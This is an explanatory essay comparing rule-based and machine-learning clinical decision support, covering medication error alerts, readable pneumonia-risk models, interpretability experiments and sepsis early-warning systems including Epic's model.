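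MedAware, an Israeli company, sells a program of this kind. Gordon Schiff and colleagues tested it on past records and judged three quarters of the alerts they reviewed to be valid. They judged 75% of those, or about 56% of the whole sample, to be clinically useful.

*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) compared MedAware with existing rule-based alerts on outpatient records from two academic medical centres. MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, and the existing system would not have produced 68.2% of them. Reviewers examined a random sample of 300 and judged 79.7% clinically valid. The two methods detect different things, but the 68.2% does not show how many of the rules' alerts MedAware would have missed. The data came from 2009 to 2013, so no prescriber saw these alerts in time to act on them.

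Doctors at Sheba Medical Center in Israel saw the program's alerts. According to the center, the program monitored prescriptions across the hospital for 16 months, and physicians analysed the results in one medical division. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports 78,017 prescriptions, 282 alerts and 135 prescriptions that doctors stopped or changed. Those 135 amount to 48% of the alerts, though other accounts of the study give 43%. Reviewers judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid.

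A newer program, MedGuard, compares prescriptions with the patient's recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a 2025 study of its use in practice, still cites an override rate of 46.2% to 96.2% for rule-based systems. MedGuard's alerts were fairly rare, and doctors accepted more than half of them.

| System | Alerts per 100 drug orders | Alerts that doctors followed |
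| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, two Saudi hospitals | 87 | 4.8% |
| MedAware, Sheba | 0.4 | 43%–48% |
| MedGuard | 2.3 | 56.6% |

Following an alert means different things in different rows. A doctor could accept MedGuard's advice by changing the prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis to the record. If the doctor forgot to record a patient's diabetes, adding the diagnosis makes the record more accurate, but the patient still gets the same drug. The MedGuard study also had no comparison group.

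### How fair is the comparison?

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 collection of case studies, compares MedAware with Sheba's older rule-based alerts. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts. Its alerts were 5 times more clinically relevant and caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes.

The last ratio probably compares changes per alert, which would mean that doctors acted on around 5% of the rule alerts. If both systems covered the same prescriptions, the rules would have produced about 28,000 alerts to MedAware's 282, and led to roughly 1,500 changes, about ten times as many as MedAware caused. If MedAware had instead caused eight times as many changes in total, the rules would have caused only about 17, a response rate of 0.06%. That is far lower than the rate for even the most ignored systems in Poly and colleagues' review.

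On this reading, the rules produced about 19 alerts for each change and MedAware produced two. MedAware was much less of a burden, but a hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware might lose many useful corrections. The number lost depends on how often the changes were improvements, which a count of changes does not measure.

MedAware also has a commercial interest in these results. Its marketing page and the 2026 case study make the same three claims in nearly the same words. When Schiff's study came out, MedCity News quoted one of the study's investigators from a MedAware press release. The results may still be right, but more evidence from people with no connection to the company would be useful. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 scoping review, lists the Sheba study as covering a single centre and a restricted population.

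The low number of alerts may also depend more on how people set up the program than on whether it learned from data. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared a commercial alert system with an older one and found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides in the commercial system. At Partners, a committee had spent years removing interaction rules that caused false alarms, and prescribers accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, close to MedAware's figure at Sheba. Any system will annoy its users less if it shows only alerts with strong support, and a hospital can achieve this by removing written rules or by raising a model's threshold.

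The two methods also fail in different ways. A model of normal prescribing learns the habits of the doctors in its data, including their bad ones. Among the 496 interaction overrides that Slight and colleagues reviewed, 37 were for simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, with amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. If doctors in a hospital often prescribe the two together, a model trained on their records may give the pair a high probability and raise no alert. A written rule can flag a combination however common it is. The model may also flag the correct treatment for a rare disease because that treatment is so unusual.

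*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* notes that the Sheba study does not describe MedAware's learning process, probably for commercial reasons. Doctors still acted on nearly half of its alerts. They could often have checked an alert about a mismatched drug without knowing how the model worked, for example by confirming whether the patient had diabetes. A warning about something that has not happened yet, such as sepsis, is harder to check this way. None of the studies compared the same alerts with and without reasons, so they cannot separate the effect of opacity from the effect of having fewer and better alerts.

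### Giving the alert to someone else

Some developers combine rules with machine learning. Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning–based clinical decision support system to identify prescriptions*, tested a hybrid that estimates how likely a patient's prescriptions are to need a pharmacist's review. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, reports that the hybrid caught 74% of the orders that required a pharmacist to intervene, and that 74% of the orders it flagged did need attention. In September 2026, Jeong, Heo and colleagues published an external validation of another hybrid for reviewing prescriptions, in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*. One of the institutions behind it is a company, ZerOne AI.

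With this arrangement, a pharmacist deals with the one in four alerts that are false alarms, and the doctor hears only about the problems the pharmacist confirms. Checking prescriptions is already the pharmacist's job, and she may have more time than the doctor to read the record. But the program misses about a quarter of the orders that need her attention, so she still has to check some prescriptions it did not flag.

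## Learned models that can be read: pneumonia risk and apartment prices

Readers of the Sheba study could judge MedAware's model only by its alerts, but some learned models are readable. The best-known argument for using them comes from a pneumonia study in the 1990s.

### A rule about asthma

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Treating mild cases at home would be cheaper and more comfortable for the patients, but about one in nine of the hospital patients in the researchers' data died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model for predicting who would die. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, with 46 facts about each patient, such as age, other diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings.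 They built the models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the methods produced a learned model that reads like a rule-based system. A program, rather than a person, wrote its if-then rules by searching the records for findings that went with survival or death. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two examples. A patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is at high risk. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strength of the rules on each side.

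Another rule the program learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they did better than average. If doctors had used the rule to decide who could stay at home, they would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk of death.

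Rich Caruana co-authored the 1997 study, so he was in a position to know, but he wrote his account about two decades later. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among the inputs but print no rule about it.

They did describe the underlying flaw. Every patient in the records had been in hospital, so the models predicted the risk of death with hospital care, while doctors needed to know the risk without it. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model built from these records relies on the assumption that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well at home. Someone could have spotted this problem from a description of the data, without reading any of the rules. The asthma rule identified a group of patients whom the assumption would harm.

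### Why the group withheld the neural network

The group planned a clinical trial. According to Caruana and colleagues, the group's most accurate models were neural networks. The network in the 1997 study fed its inputs into eight intermediate units. Each unit computed a weighted sum of the inputs and applied a curved function to it, and a final unit combined the eight results into a predicted risk of death. Training set about 600 weights.

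The network had learned from the same records, so the researchers were sure it had picked up the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. They withheld the network because they did not know what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home, and nobody would have known to look for the error.

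The group decided to use only models that people could understand, such as logistic regression, which in its basic form gives each input a single weight. The group's logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but a researcher could fix this by changing asthma's negative weight to a positive one or to zero.

The rule sets were readable because a doctor could consider each rule on its own. A doctor can see that something is wrong with a rule about asthma, whereas a weight connecting blood pressure to the third intermediate unit has no medical meaning by itself. Size was not what made the rule sets readable, since each set in the 1997 study contained 90 to 427 rules and 192 to 1,040 conditions, and some were larger than the network. Reading the rules one at a time still would not have revealed everything, because several could apply to the same patient and outvote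 one another.

The researchers could also have tested the network without reading it, by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the two risks. They could then have done the same for the other inputs. I suspect this would have caught the asthma error. It would have been less reliable for patterns that depend on several inputs at once, such as one that appears only in older women with low sodium. Forty-six inputs form 1,035 pairs, and far more groups of three or four.

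### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone, and each curve f shows how much one input, x, adds to or subtracts from the score. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the more general version, training determines each curve's shape from the records.

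The researchers then added terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can read each pair as a coloured map with one input along each side. The map for age and cancer, for instance, shows that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The final model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs and had 56 terms in all.

The program converts the total score to a risk using the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. Suppose a patient is 86, which adds 0.35, and has a temperature above 41.5°C, which adds about 1. If her other terms add up to zero, her score is −0.85 and her risk is 30%. Her doctor can see that most of the increase came from the fever, and can take her temperature again.

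### Reading and editing the curves

The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It reaches zero at around 70 and 0.35 at 86, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance, and that the jump at 86 may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. The curve falls above 100, but the researchers think this is probably not real because so few patients were that old.

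The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero and nobody a rate between 40 and 120, because the database recorded a zero whenever a value was normal or missing, as Cooper and colleagues had noted in 1997. If a hospital connected the model to a monitor that sent real heart rates, a normal rate of 80 would fall on a part of the model's heart-rate curve where there was no patient data. A doctor could see this problem by looking at the curve and the spread of the data, but not from the final risk alone.

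The asthma pattern was there as well. Suppose the patient in the example has asthma, and that this subtracts 0.5 from her score (an invented figure). An expert can change that term and leave the others alone:

| Asthma term | Total score | Risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5, as learned | −1.35 | 21% |
| 0, removed | −0.85 | 30% |
| +0.5, redrawn by an expert | −0.35 | 41% |

The expert cannot tell from the records which of the last two rows is right, because the records include no asthma patients treated at home. Removing the term is the smaller change, but the model then assigns these patients ordinary risk, while Caruana and colleagues say their risk without hospital care is much higher. The expert has to find a better figure elsewhere or make a judgement.

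Editing the finished model also has an advantage over removing asthma from the data and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing one input can change the curves for the others. Many people with asthma wheeze, so retraining might shift part of the false benefit to wheezing, where it would be harder to recognise.

The curves showed two more suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, possibly because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s group had not recognised either problem, even though it had readable models too. People can find such errors in a readable model, but only if someone examines the right term and doubts it.

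### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions whenever they can. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common alternative, which is to keep an opaque model and add an after-the-fact explanation. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, the user does not know when she is looking at the other 10%. (Experiments have since tested such explanations on clinicians.)

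Rudin also argues that an opaque model's estimate is hard to correct for facts the model may have left out. American courts use a secret program called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. According to Rudin, its estimate does not depend on how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know that the program leaves it out. A doctor deciding whether to override a predicted risk has the same difficulty when she can see that a patient is frail. Unless she knows whether the prediction already reflects frailty, she may count it twice or not at all. With a drug alert, she can usually tell from the wording that such a fact is missing.

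Opaque models can also hide data-entry errors, especially when they need a lot of data. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin's preferred alternative for the same task has three rules based on age and past crimes, so a judge could check every input in a minute.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

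These arguments would be weaker if readable models made much worse predictions. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful measurements, like the pneumonia records. She reports that her three-rule model was as accurate as COMPAS. In her work on electrical failures in New York City, different methods performed within 1% of each other on the same data, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data.

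Caruana and colleagues compared methods on the pneumonia records and on a larger set of records for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
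| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The last two methods combine many decision trees. The additive model with pairs did slightly better than both on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on returns to hospital. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say that the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records. That would put it at about 0.86, about the same as the additive model.

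The 1997 study supports the same conclusion, though less firmly than it first seems to. When each of the eight models picked out the patients most likely to survive, the death rates in those groups were within one percentage point of one another. But most of the rates were only between zero and three percent, so a one-point gap could matter. The test set of 4,352 cases was also far too small to distinguish the models. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a real difference from logistic regression would take about 450,000 cases on average.

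The best evidence against Rudin comes from a different pneumonia dataset, on which Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. An additive model might have closed this large gap, but they do not report trying one. The 1990s group may therefore have given up a good deal of accuracy by choosing logistic regression. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, a later paper from the project, Cooper (2005) argues for seeking models with the highest possible predictive performance.

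Rudin's claim holds up reasonably well for tables of measurements, provided that "readable" includes additive models as well as the simplest ones. It is less certain for images, where she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains and that readability is much harder to define, though she thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. All these comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about newer opaque models.

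A higher AUC does not always mean a safer model. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma had the same unusually good survival. Removing the asthma term would probably make the model safer but slightly lower its score, so a group that chose the model with the highest score would tend to keep the error. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that even a model that had learned from a million patients and scored 0.95 would not be safe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it.

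The model for returns to hospital is also much harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they affect a particular patient's prediction. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top terms showed 19 inpatient stays in the past year. A doctor could confirm that from the record in seconds. But as many as 100 terms may be relevant to one patient, and few doctors would read past the first handful.

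### Apartment prices with the formula displayed or hidden

The people who read Caruana's model were researchers looking for faults in it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps ordinary users, in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. The team registered its hypotheses in advance, so it could not choose them to fit the results. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model.

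The simpler version of the model used two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight inputs and gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments. Some participants saw the formula for their version, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

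In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Another group worked without a model.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version. On ordinary apartments, everyone with a model did better than those without one, but they would have done better still by accepting the model's price.

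The last two apartments were traps. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-input model priced it at $1,190,000, though it had sold for $649,000. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula gives:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

More than $1 million of that comes from the bathrooms. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not, even though they could see that the model added $350,000 for a third bathroom, which is not worth that much in a one-bedroom apartment.

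The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole country, in case New York's prices had confused the first group. They got the same result. The effect was modest. Judging from their test statistics, the gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and a third of a standard deviation in the second, so the two groups' answers overlapped heavily. The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. Both groups moved about equally far from the model's price for that apartment, but those who saw the formula made larger errors.

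### Was there too much information?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. Participants busy with the formula might have paid less attention to the apartment and missed its odd layout. Another possible cause was anchoring. People who understood the formula could accurately guess the inflated price it would give, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate, so it may have pulled their estimate upwards.

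Their third experiment gave some support to both ideas. A thousand people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, the people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than those who didn't. They had already looked at each apartment without distraction, and the number on the screen was their own first estimate.

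The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $700,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.1 million, the weight is 400,000 / 800,000, or 0.5. The average weight did not differ reliably between people who saw the two-input formula and people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. Attributing the predictions to a human expert also made no difference.

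This procedure resembles ONCOCIN's critiquing. However, in a pilot for the experiment, where people gave a first estimate for each apartment just before seeing the model's price, those who had seen the two-input formula began to give estimates close to the model's. They had apparently learned how much the formula added for a bathroom. A doctor who works with a readable model for years might likewise learn its weights, and her first judgement would then no longer be an independent check.

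The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation more directly. Eight hundred people used the two-input model, with the formula visible or hidden, and did not have to guess its predictions. For two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms each, half the participants also saw a red message about the unusual combination.

As before, people who saw the formula did worse on both apartments when there was no message. Estimates improved overall with the message, and the researchers found no significant difference between the people who saw the formula and those who did not. But the test statistics suggest that nearly half of the gap remained on the smaller apartment.

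These results fit the overload account but do not prove it. People who understand a formula may simply trust it more, and a red warning would reduce that trust as well as draw attention to the bathrooms. The two-input formula also contains only three numbers, which seems too few to overload people. If overload were the whole explanation, the eight-input formula should have made people clearly worse at spotting the mistakes, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs. However, people who saw the eight-input formula made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

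Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a program could warn users about unusual cases automatically. In their experiment, they knew which apartments were unusual and why the model would fail. A real detector would miss some unusual patients and flag many for whom the advice was fine. Too many irrelevant warnings could cause alert fatigue.

### Explaining an insulin dose

The apartment experiments displayed a whole model, but many programs explain one piece of advice at a time. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of doing this. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose a dose of insulin with advice from a program.

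One kind of explanation gave a rule. For instance, the program might recommend a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and add that it would have recommended a normal dose above 30 degrees. The other kind cited past cases, such as a similar day when a lower dose had been correct and a much hotter day when a normal dose had been correct. A control group got no explanation.

The researchers expected the rules to help people understand the program without persuading them much, and the examples to be more persuasive. The rules did improve understanding slightly. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation.

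Van der Waa and colleagues think this happened because the explanations described a single decision without giving the reasons behind it. Clancey had made the same complaint about MYCIN. A rule about 10 and 30 degrees does not explain why temperature should affect insulin, so a volunteer with no experience of diabetes could not judge whether the rule was sensible. People with diabetes might have done better, but the researchers excluded them because their experience could have distorted the comparison.

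### Auditing a model and judging a case

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they designed the odd apartments in their experiments by looking at the formula, noticing the large value it gave a bathroom, and working out where that would cause a mistake. The formula helped them anticipate the mistake, but it hindered the participants, who saw the same number and were less likely to correct the mistake.

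The researchers were looking for a way to make the model fail, so they knew what they wanted from the formula. Similarly, Caruana and colleagues could check whether each pneumonia curve made medical sense, with no patient waiting. An expert who spent five minutes on each of the 56 terms would finish in less than five hours, and one correction would protect every later patient. A doctor with two minutes for a patient would have about two seconds per term.

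The doctor also has a harder question to answer than an auditor, who can reject the asthma term because it is wrong for asthma patients in general. The doctor has to decide whether the advice is wrong for a particular patient, and the error may come from something the model leaves out. The two-input apartment formula did not include bedrooms, so participants could find the mistake only by looking at the apartment. Time spent on the formula may have left them less time to do that.

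A readable model could still help some users at the bedside. Most doctors know that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia, so if a model showed asthma lowering the risk, they might well question it. Participants in the apartment study were not estate agents, and volunteers in the insulin study did not have diabetes, so specialists might use the same information better.

The evidence for auditing is also weaker than the evidence about users. The pneumonia case had no control group, comes from researchers who were promoting a new kind of readable model, and can't show how many errors went unnoticed. A fair test would give doctors plenty of time with a model containing several planted errors, then compare how many they caught with the curves visible and how many they caught by running example patients through an opaque version.

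## Sepsis alerts: from written criteria to learned models

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, its most severe form, the circulation also starts to fail, and up to 45% of patients may die. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* attributes about 11 million deaths worldwide to sepsis in 2017. It also cites a study in which each hour's delay in treating septic shock was associated with a 7.6% increase in mortality.

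Early antibiotics and fluids can save patients with sepsis, but staff first have to recognize it, and a fast pulse or a fever has many less serious causes. Hospitals therefore want software that monitors every patient's measurements and warns staff early. The nurse who gets the warning has far less time to examine it than Caruana and colleagues had to examine their pneumonia model, and the warning may be about something that has not happened yet.

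The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals have used two such systems, one based on written criteria and a later one based on a learned model.

### Four abnormal signs out of six

Umscheid, Betesh and colleagues (2015), in *Development, Implementation, and Impact of an Automated Early Warning and Response System*, describe the rule-based system, which went live in September 2012. It counted how many of six criteria a patient met and sent an alert when the count reached four. The patient in this table is invented:

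| Measurement | Counts as abnormal | Patient | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | Below 36°C or above 38°C | 38.4°C | Yes |
| Heart rate | Above 90 | 112 | Yes |
| Breathing | Above 20 breaths a minute, or low carbon dioxide in the blood | 18 | No |
| White blood cells | Below 4,000 or above 12,000, or over 10% immature cells | 13,500 | Yes |
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 100 | 96 | Yes |
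| Lactate, a sign of poor blood flow to the tissues | Above 2.2 | Not tested | No |

A nurse can check every line. If she takes the blood pressure again and gets 104, the patient meets only three criteria and would not have set off the alert. She might also notice that the white cell count is from yesterday. The program accepted laboratory results up to 48 hours old.

For each alert, the hospitals assigned the nurse a task in the electronic record to verify the vital signs that triggered the alert and look for worsening trends. Nurses completed more than 99% of these tasks. The nurse, the doctor on duty and a rapid response coordinator also had to meet at the bedside within 30 minutes, and did so more than 90% of the time.

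Guidi, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning and Response*, surveyed staff soon after they received an alert. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis*, a summary by the physician Chen (2016), reports that in about a third of cases staff judged the values behind the alert to be wrong, normal for that patient or unimportant. Staff could make that judgement only because they knew which values had triggered the alert.

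Nobody could tell from reading the criteria how many patients the rule would miss, so Umscheid and colleagues tested it on 4,575 past patients. The rule flagged 180, of whom 46 (26%) went to intensive care, needed an emergency team or died during their stay. But its sensitivity was only 16%, so about five out of six patients with one of those outcomes never had an alert. The researchers worried that staff would come to rely on the system and overlook the patients it missed. After the launch, outcomes for patients without alerts stayed the same, which is reassuring but only a rough test of whether staff were overlooking them.

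### The same patient with 587 inputs

In *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) trained the newer system, a random forest, on 162,212 hospital stays. It combined 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. Its 587 inputs included the highest, lowest and average values of some measurements over the past 24 hours, and how fast those measurements were changing.

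The alert showed that the system had fired, along with recent laboratory results and 48 hours of vital signs. It did not show which of these measurements had raised the patient's risk. If the nurse repeated the blood pressure and got 104, she could not tell whether the alert would still have fired.

A list of the most important inputs would not have helped her much. The paper gives the top twenty, and the most influential, the latest diastolic blood pressure, has a weight of only 0.016. The third is whether the patient was on the lung ward's service, which is not a sign of illness. The twenty weights add up to 0.25. If the weights of all the inputs add up to 1, as they normally do in the software the team used, the other 567 inputs made up about three quarters of the total.

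The nurse could still examine the patient, but this was a weaker check than it had been with the written criteria. Only 11% of flagged patients met the study's definition of severe sepsis or septic shock at the time of the alert, and 30% met it by 48 hours later. If a patient looked well, the nurse therefore could not tell from the examination whether the alert was false or early.

### Comparing the two systems

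| | Written criteria | Learned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live period studied | June–September 2013, three hospitals | June 2016–February 2017, two hospitals |
| Admissions with an alert | 3.5% | About 7% |
| Alerts per day | 6 | 9 |
| Outcome the alert had to predict | Intensive care, emergency team or death | Severe sepsis or septic shock |
| Sensitivity | 17% | 26% |
| Specificity | 97% | 98% |
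| Flagged patients who had the outcome | 28% | 29% |

The accuracy figures come from each system's validation on patients before its alerts went live. They slightly favour the learned model, but the two systems predicted different things. Giannini and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a lactate test and a culture and both had come back positive. An alert for a septic patient who never had those tests would count as a false alarm. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, lists the case definition and the frequency of sepsis among the factors that strongly affect such figures.

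Both teams also chose a threshold that determined how many alerts their system sent. Umscheid and colleagues required four abnormal signs. Requiring three would have caught more patients but caused more false alarms. Giannini and colleagues set their threshold to produce about ten alerts a day, partly to limit alert fatigue. A different threshold would have changed every accuracy figure in the table.

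In the survey by Guidi and colleagues, only 33% of doctors and other prescribers and 40% of nurses found the alert based on written criteria helpful, and fewer thought it had improved care. Yet 44% of prescribers and 56% of nurses said it had changed what they did. The survey covered 247 alerts, and only about half of the staff responded.

Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff about the learned model in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*. Giannini and colleagues describe the result as similar to the earlier one in that clinical teams had often suspected sepsis before the alert, so neither system gave those teams much new information.

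The effects on care differed more. For each system, the researchers compared a silent period, when the program identified patients without alerting anyone, with a period of live alerts.

| Flagged patients | Written criteria, silent → live | Learned model, silent → live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluids within 3 hours | 15% → 26% | 21.7% → 25.5% |
| Antibiotics within 3 hours | 13% → 23% | 17.3% → 16.9% |
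| Lactate test within 3 hours | 10% → 23% | 8.0% → 11.7% |
| Blood cultures within 3 hours | 11% → 18% | 14.0% → 15.7% |
| Median time to intensive care | 21 → 11 hours | 16 → 8 hours |
| Died in hospital | 9% → 8% | 10.6% → 10.3% |

All four kinds of early care increased significantly with the written criteria, but only fluids and lactate tests did with the learned model. Neither system significantly reduced deaths. The faster transfer to intensive care was statistically significant only for the learned model, and came mainly from patients whose doctors had not yet ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. In that group the median wait fell from 24 hours to 8, so the model may have helped most when doctors had not yet noticed the sepsis.

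Giannini and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why staff acted more on the written criteria than on the learned model. The model's lack of transparency may have reduced trust in it. Many of its alerts also came hours before the patient looked ill, when it was unclear whether antibiotics or further tests would help. Early alerts from a fully transparent model would have raised the same uncertainty.

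The studies were also three years apart. By 2016, 21.7% of flagged patients got fluids within three hours even without an alert, compared with 15% in 2012, so there may have been less room for improvement. Sepsis care could also have improved for other reasons between the 2012 and 2013 periods. The patients differed too, since the learned model screened only people who had been in hospital for more than 24 hours. To isolate the effect of showing reasons, a hospital would need to send the same alerts to everyone and show the reasons for a random half of them.

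### How an audit exposed Epic's model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which the pneumonia researchers had preferred because people could read its weights. But Epic's model was proprietary, so nurses who saw its score could not read the weights behind it, even though the formula was fairly simple.

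Andrew Wong and others published an outside validation of this model in 2021. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, gives the sensitivity as 33% and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis as 12%. For every 100 patients with sepsis, that means:

- patients with sepsis flagged: 33
- patients with sepsis missed: 67
- all patients flagged: 33 / 0.12 = 275
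- false alarms: 275 − 33 = 242
- flagged patients per true case: 275 / 33 = 8.3

If assessing a flagged patient takes ten minutes, staff would spend about 83 minutes for each case of sepsis they found, and two thirds of sepsis cases would still trigger no alert.

A nurse could have noticed that most alerts on her ward were false, but she could not have noticed that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. Even if she remembered a few septic patients who had no alert, she would not know how many there were across the hospital or whether that number was unusual.

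The researchers found the problem by auditing outcomes, comparing the model's scores for all patients with what the records later showed. This method does not require understanding the model, and Umscheid and colleagues had used it on their readable rule.

An audit can show that a model is performing badly without showing why. One likely reason for the poor performance of Epic's model was visible in its list of inputs, which included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and she then gets an alert for a condition she already suspects. Someone reading the inputs could have questioned this, as an expert might question the asthma rule, but would have needed data on outcomes to find out how much it mattered.

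The 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's score fell when researchers used only earlier data. The score was 87% with data from the whole hospital stay, 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The commentary describes these figures as the share of high-risk patients identified, but that seems inconsistent with its statement that the model missed two thirds of cases. They look more like AUC values, where guessing scores 50%. If so, the model had almost no ability to identify patients before their doctors began to worry about them.

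An audit can therefore make a model look good if it counts alerts that arrive too late to help. It can also record a useful alert as a false alarm. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient gets antibiotics before any organ is damaged, the case would not meet a definition of sepsis that requires organ damage.

Results for this version of the model also varied widely among hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic gave a more favourable account in a Healthcare IT News interview, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, where it claimed that its model was more sensitive than common scoring methods and alerted for 27% fewer patients. In one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's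 alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary.

### What changed in version 2

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the old weighted sum. Each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

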